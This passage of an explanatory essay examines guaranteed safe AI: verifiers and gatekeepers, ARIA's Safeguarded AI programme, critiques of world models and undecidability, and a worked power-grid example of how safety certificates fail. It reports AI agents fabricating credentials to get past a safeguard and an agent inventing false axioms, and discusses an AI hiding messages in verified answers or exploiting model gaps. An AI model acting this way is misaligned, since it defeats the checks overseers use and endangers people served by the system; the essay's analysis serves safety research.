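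For proofs about actions, a gatekeeper program blocks any action by the AI that the verifier has not approved. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that checking agents while they run is the most mature approach and the only one already in commercial use. But these checks cover only the next step or few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The survey also finds that when rules are translated automatically from ordinary language into logic, the resulting statements are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning.

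One way to make short-range checks useful is to pair the AI with a simple, cautious backup controller. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict the AI's long-term behavior, but someone must first prove that the backup works from every state in which it might take control.

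*Emergent Formal Verification* (2026) describes a working checker called substrate-guard for five types of AI output. It uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true. Suppose an AI writes a rule that sets a heater's power to 2 × (20 − t) at temperature t, and the power must never exceed 50. A checker can use Z3 to search for a temperature between −10 and 30 that breaks the limit. Z3 finds one, such as −10, where the power is 60, and the checker rejects the rule. If Z3 had shown that no such temperature exists, that would have proved that the rule keeps the power within the limit across that range.

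Substrate-guard gave the right answer on all 135 test cases, with a median time of under 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run such checks before every action. The accuracy figure is less informative, because the tool's developers reported the test and a perfect score on 135 randomly chosen cases would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 2.2% (at 95% confidence). The score also does not measure whether the rules capture what people mean by safety.

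### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tried to put the framework into practice through a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Ammann, another of the framework's authors, now directs the programme. Ammann says ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

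| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded, with £18 million from the machine-learning part |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI for the gatekeeper | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy, transport, health and other fields | Second phase cancelled, replaced by cybersecurity projects |

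In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first cancellation. He said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would probably appear anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every team.

The change to the applications affected the original aims more. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. It had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market, but ARIA says rapid progress has disproved this. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

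ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because there was already evidence that verification helps. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* says that teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline of 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team.

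The results so far are mostly groundwork. Of 22 theory projects that ARIA listed in August 2026, 15 were active and seven had closed. The University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams had received money for applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses. Another developed a method for coordinating large numbers of devices on an electricity grid, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*. ARIA has not reported an AI system that runs a grid or a supply chain under a proved safety guarantee.

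The programme stopped funding new attempts at a gatekeeper for the physical world before anyone had built one, so it has not shown whether the idea works. Most of its new money is for proofs about software.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues that a proof can only concern a simplified model, and that engineers will not have models good enough for the threats people fear most. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. He also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state of a complex system to make a model's predictions reliable.

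Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. A conservative model includes every behavior that could really happen and some that could not. Anything proved about all the behaviors in the model is therefore also true of the world, and the proof does not need complete data about the starting state.

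This is the same idea as refinement in the seL4 proof, where the C code does only what the specification allows. Isabelle could check that because the C code has a formal description, but no proof assistant can check that the world does only what a model allows. Experiments and expert judgment have to support that step, and a model that allows too much will make the verifier reject useful actions.

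Ammann gives the example of a robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation to play table tennis. The designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that simple models can be very useful, but, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error. She suggests that a monitor could compare observations with the model and hand control to a backup when they diverge. This would help only if the divergence appeared before the damage occurred.

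Another reply is that designers can ask narrower questions. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticize the idea of a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson thinks predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds says it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann answers that a guarantee need not predict the course of a disease. Scientists could model whether each viral protein helps the virus through the membrane of a human cell, looking only at a patch 100 nanometres in radius. If none does, the virus cannot infect people.

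Answering her question is far easier than simulating a body, though she concedes that the full screening system she has in mind is beyond current abilities. Her question also covers less. A ban on viruses that can enter cells would block some useful gene therapies, while a sequence for a toxin that acts outside cells could pass. Dalrymple and colleagues make both a narrow and a broad proposal. Their list of easy early products includes a synthesizer that cannot make certain known pathogens, but elsewhere in the paper they want AI to screen out any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. The reply defends the narrow proposal well, but the critics' doubts about the broad one remain.

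Ammann recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well. She does not expect it to make chatbots safe, because ordinary conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also does not expect it to work where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

Dickson asks how, in practice, anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. This could work for a chip in a data centre, but her 2026 plan still lists the problem among the programme's open challenges.

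### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds objects that guaranteed safe AI replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers list specific threats and work out whether each one is real. He supports verified software but does not think it can replace general AI systems, because hand-written or generated programs will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also says that limiting AI to harmless tools would not last, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

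Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over testing, where the assumption that the tests resemble actual use often goes unstated, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, and that if such planning is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that no human expert can audit.

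Some critics worry that a capable AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes verification. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that answer or none, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If k answers are acceptable, the choice can convey up to log₂(k + 1) bits, which is 10 bits for 1,023 acceptable answers. The proposal suits mathematical problems with a single solution better than tasks such as running a supply chain, where many plans could be acceptable.

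Both sides favor using several methods at once, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position. It ranks formal verification ninth in importance and says that verification can secure many vulnerable components but cannot eliminate all risks.

### The argument from undecidability

A more theoretical objection is that proving an AI safe is mathematically impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases this objection on Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

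No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. For any harmless computation C, one can write a program that runs C and then does something unsafe. That program is unsafe exactly when C finishes, so an algorithm that could determine whether any program is unsafe could also determine whether C finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every C.

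Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would be a general AI that also needs checking.

The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove particular programs safe, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. A verifier can reject any program that comes without a proof, even though some of those programs are safe. Designers can then build systems in ways that make them easier to prove safe, and Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI developers use only finite designs that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this makes a fixed system checkable, but objects that the AI may change into something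 that nobody has checked. However, operators could check each new version as a new system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shutting an AI down, or switching it to a safe mode, if it has not passed a new verification by a set time.

Undecidability therefore limits how freely a verified AI can change, but it does not make verified AI impossible. Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Gumbau Mezquita notes that even for a fixed, finite system, where an answer always exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

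## What the record implies for a proved AI guarantee

Suppose an AI system decides every few minutes how much power each station on an electricity grid should generate. A verifier has certified that, relative to the system's world model, the probability that the system will overload a line is at most one in a million per year. This system is imaginary, but Ammann's programme lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration. PSAL Oxford, which is developing AI agents to coordinate small devices on the grid, writes that the lack of safety guarantees keeps the industry from adopting such agents.

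### Five ways for the certificate to fail

Imagine three identical lines connect a power station to a city, and each overheats above 500 MW. At peak demand the AI sends 900 MW, so each line carries 300 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is safe. If two fail, the last one carries all 900 MW and overloads. Suppose demand peaks once a year, and each line has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being out of service at that moment. There are three ways to lose two lines, so the probability of an overload seems to be 3 × (1/2,000)², or 0.75 in a million, and the plan passes.

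That calculation is valid only if the lines fail independently. If one outage in ten takes out two lines because the same storm hits both, the probability rises to about 1 in 7,000. A paper proof might multiply the probabilities without mentioning independence, which would be an argument error. The closest precedent is OCB2, whose proof combined two sound results without checking that a necessary condition held. A proof assistant would reject the multiplication until independence was proved or added as an assumption. Machine checking would therefore remove the argument error, but the proof could still rest on an explicit, false assumption that storms don't make the lines fail together.

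The certificate covers only overloaded lines, and grids can fail in other ways. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage rose too high, the first blackout of its kind according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. Operators had just damped some power swings with measures that left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. Generators then began to disconnect because of the high voltage. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a failure caused by overvoltage.

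No AI was dispatching that grid, but an AI could satisfy a certificate against overloads throughout a blackout like that one. It might also make such a blackout more likely, since keeping lines lightly loaded is an easy way to avoid overloads. This would be a specification error like the one in IronFleet, where a verified server could meet its specification and still execute a customer's order twice. Machine checking would not remove this error, and letting AI write the specification could add more. In studies reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, AI translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time.

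An earlier power grid was misjudged partly because its model was wrong. On 10 August 1996, a failure that began with lines sagging into trees cut power to 7.49 million customers in western North America. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt later simulated the event with the region's standard model (*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, 1999). The simulated grid stayed stable as its power swings died out, but the real swings grew until the grid broke into four pieces.

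The standard model oversimplified a long-distance direct-current line that had made the swings worse. It left out automatic controls at several hydroelectric plants and assumed that large steam plants would respond to a drop in frequency faster than they do. It also represented demand too simply for a summer Saturday, when much of it came from air conditioners and irrigation. After the engineers corrected these errors, the simulation closely matched the recordings. That match is weaker evidence that the model would predict the next disturbance, because they had adjusted it to fit this one.

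Even a flawless machine-checked proof that the standard grid model was stable would not have kept the real grid from collapsing. The closest precedent is WPA2, whose proofs left out key installation. In both cases, researchers corrected the model only after the real system failed.

Spain's blackout also involved implementation gaps. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings, which determine when a generator disconnects, differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A world model based on the required settings would show some generators staying connected at voltages where the real ones disconnect. Similarly, in the FREAK attack, clients accepted weak keys that the TLS standard did not allow. Machine checking can prove that the AI's own software meets its specification, down to the compiled code, as it did for seL4. It cannot establish how other companies have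 configured their generators, so somebody has to inspect or test those generators.

The trusted base includes the proof checker, the gatekeeper that acts on its results, and the sensors that measure the state of the grid. If an unusually large plan crashed the verifier, a gatekeeper that treats the absence of an objection as approval would accept the plan unchecked. IronFleet's build tool had this fault. Machine checking would not remove it, because the proof depends on the faulty part. Designers can reduce the danger by having the gatekeeper reject any plan without a complete proof and by running a second checker that somebody else wrote.

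### From the certified bound to the actual risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of harm only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

For the grid, let harm mean that the AI's dispatch causes a major blackout in a given year. The argument is sound if none of the five kinds of error is large enough to matter, which includes the specification covering such blackouts. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a 1% chance of harm each year. Both numbers are invented. Then

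P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0002.

This is about 1 in 5,000, or 200 times the certified bound, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table shows how the figure changes with the inputs.

| Certified bound | Chance argument is unsound | Yearly chance of harm if unsound | Overall risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
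| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 1% | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 1% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 10% | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 0.1% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 in 330,000 |

Tightening the bound a thousandfold barely changes the risk, but cutting either of the other two inputs tenfold reduces it almost tenfold. For the possibility of a flaw to add no more risk than the certified bound, those two inputs must multiply to one in a million or less, such as 1 in 1,000 each.

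When the certified risk is close to zero, a flaw in the proof probably means that the true risk is higher, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that with ordinary probabilities, a flaw can also mean that the true risk is lower.

A 2% chance of an unsound argument is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat a field's retraction rate as a lower limit on its rate of serious flaws. Most of the cryptographic proofs that researchers have mechanized contained some flaw, though usually a harmless one.

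The chance of harm given a flaw is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. One influential analysis estimated that RHIC, an American particle collider, had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. But nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark, later a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, at one in a trillion.

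Ord and colleagues also split soundness into three parts: the theory is adequate, the model derived from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. For the grid, suppose the chance of being right is 99.5% for the physics, 99% for the world model and specification together, and 99.5% for the proof. Multiplying these gives a 98% chance that the argument is sound. If machine checking made the proof certain, the chance of a flaw would fall from 2% to 1.5%, and the yearly risk from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 6,600. With these numbers, perfecting the model and specification would reduce the risk by twice as much.

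Years of safe operation would be only weak evidence that the argument is sound. If it is unsound and the risk of a blackout is 1% a year, there is still an 82% chance of no blackout in 20 years. Twenty years without one would therefore lower the chance of a flaw only from 2% to 1.6% (0.02 × 0.82 / (0.02 × 0.82 + 0.98)).

### How a grid differs from a protocol

The record of security protocols may be too optimistic a guide to AI guarantees. The core of the Needham-Schroeder protocol is only three messages long, yet Lowe's attack on it went unnoticed for 17 years. A world model of a power grid has to describe thousands of machines, the weather and the people who use electricity. Protocol analysts can also assume the worst case, in which the attacker has complete control of the network, but an engineer who assumed that the weather and customers could do anything could not prove any dispatch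 plan safe.

Protocols have also had decades of attackers, who could try ideas easily and as often as they liked. Grid models face a serious test only when something goes wrong, and ordinary testing cannot replace this. Rushby (2009) writes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that random testing can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. He cites a calculation that testing software to the standard for airliners could take 114,000 years. Operators would need about three million years without an overload to show by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a grid's risk of overload is below one in a million a year.

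The record may be too pessimistic in other respects. Most of the failed proofs were on paper, whereas developers would machine-check an AI guarantee from the start. They can also make the world model conservative. For example, the model can let each generator disconnect at any voltage within a wide band, rather than only at the required voltage, so that the proof covers any wrong setting inside the band. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way, by listing a range of possible behaviors and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them.

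AI systems can also learn parts of the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports progress on this, citing research in which AI systems learned world models with measurable error. But a measurement made under past conditions might not hold after the AI has changed how the grid runs.

A separate monitor could provide further protection, but two teams that built separate world models of a grid might make the same mistakes, especially if they used the same data. Experiments showed that when several teams write the same program, the versions often fail on the same inputs, so letting the versions vote adds less reliability than engineers once hoped. Three versions that each fail one time in 1,000 would fail together only one time in a billion if their failures were independent.

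Rushby describes an arrangement that avoids this problem. A complex system does the work while a monitor watches for danger, and the monitor is simple enough that it may have no faults. A perfect monitor catches every dangerous action, whatever caused it, so the pair can fail only if the main system fails and the monitor is imperfect. Engineers can multiply the probabilities of those two conditions. If the AI would issue a dangerous plan in one year out of 100, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 a year.

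The monitor's requirements must also be right. Rushby writes that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. A monitor that measured only the load on each line would not have prevented the Spanish blackout. If the monitor relied on the verifier's world model, it would share the model's errors, so it should compare measurements directly with physical limits.

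A grid still needs a controller after the AI is shut down, so shutdown alone does not make it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car in motion and recommend a trustworthy backup. On a grid, the backup would have to act automatically. In Spain, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe just 22 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Operators had unused equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. In the formula, a good backup reduces the chance of harm when the argument is unsound. If it prevents nine blackouts in ten, the overall risk falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 48,000.

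### Would the AI find the gap?

Attackers broke proved protocols by looking for what the proofs had left out. An AI dispatcher could find such gaps just by looking for cheap plans. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that pass the verifier would overload a line, because the model overstates the line's capacity. A random passing plan is almost certainly safe, but plans that use the nonexistent capacity are likely to be cheaper. If they are always the cheapest, and the AI compares 1,000 passing plans each time, it will choose an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

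Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar effect in specifications, Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks safety may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. A proof that used the error rate of an average plan would be wrong for the plans the AI chose. The Dilithium proofs contained a related mistake because they did not account for how rejecting some signatures changed the probabilities.

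AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* reports that the UK spends over £3 billion a year on balancing its grid. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready as a safety margin. An AI saves money by reducing this margin, but this also increases the danger, because it takes the grid into conditions where engineers have the least data for checking the model.

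Some AI agents also get around checks more directly. In the study of customer transactions covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, agents made up credentials to get past a safeguard that blocked unsafe actions. The agent that verified curve25519-dalek invented false axioms when it got stuck. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) collects cases from software engineering and distinguishes those in which an AI exploited a gap to score well from those in which a faulty test accepted bad work, though both kinds can lead to the same accident.

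An AI that has seen only the world model cannot know where the model is wrong, though its search for cheap plans may still lead it to those places. A dispatcher, however, receives measurements from the real grid every few minutes and could learn where they differ from the model's predictions. A capable system would therefore probably find such gaps, and could find them faster than the people who attacked protocols did.

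Designers can make this less likely by limiting the search. In the example, an AI that compared only ten plans and accepted the cheapest would choose an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. They also suggest that the specification should forbid the AI from taking a system outside the conditions where the underlying theory is known to be accurate. For a grid, this could mean allowing only loads and voltages at which engineers have compared the model with measurements.

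### What a certificate should disclose

Saying only that the AI is "proved safe to one in a million" would leave out most of what its users need to know. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety claim state the domain, threats, time horizon and version for which it was tested. Practices that worked for protocols and verified software suggest other details to include.

| What to disclose | For the grid | Earlier practice |
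|---|---|---|
| The exact claim, with a list of what it omits | Overloaded lines only; voltage and frequency not covered | The copy of the TLS 1.3 standard that researchers annotated with what their model left out |
| Every assumption and axiom | Whether lines fail independently; the range of generator settings | CryptoProver's check for new axioms |
| The version and configuration | The grid's layout, the world model and the software build | seL4's list of verified configurations |
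| Tests of the specification and model | Whether they reveal the dangers behind the 1996 and 2025 blackouts | AlphaProof Code's test with two old Signal bugs |
| The proof files and how to rerun them | A complete run, with no skipped parts, by an outside group | Automatic proof runs after every change to Signal's ratchet |
| The backup | What triggers it, how fast it acts and which failures it cannot handle | Monitors for complex aircraft systems |

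The certificate should also have an expiry date, because a model that is adequate today may not be after the grid changes. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, recommends in a white paper that models be updated and validated after every significant change to the network, its generators or its automatic controls. It also recommends comparing them with what happened in each disturbance.

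The developers should publish their estimate of the chance that the argument is unsound, separately from the certified bound. The estimate will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to treating the chance as zero. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, after which each team criticizes the other's work. The certificate could name both teams and list the unresolved objections. Paying people to look for flaws before deployment would be more dependable than relying on the kind of rereading that exposed the flaw in OCB2.

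Operators should keep records that let investigators reconstruct each decision. Kosterev and colleagues could identify what the 1996 model lacked because instruments across the grid had recorded the failure second by second. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and plan maintenance, but an expert told Wilden (2026) that most utilities could not reconstruct what a system had read, what it had done and why (*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*).
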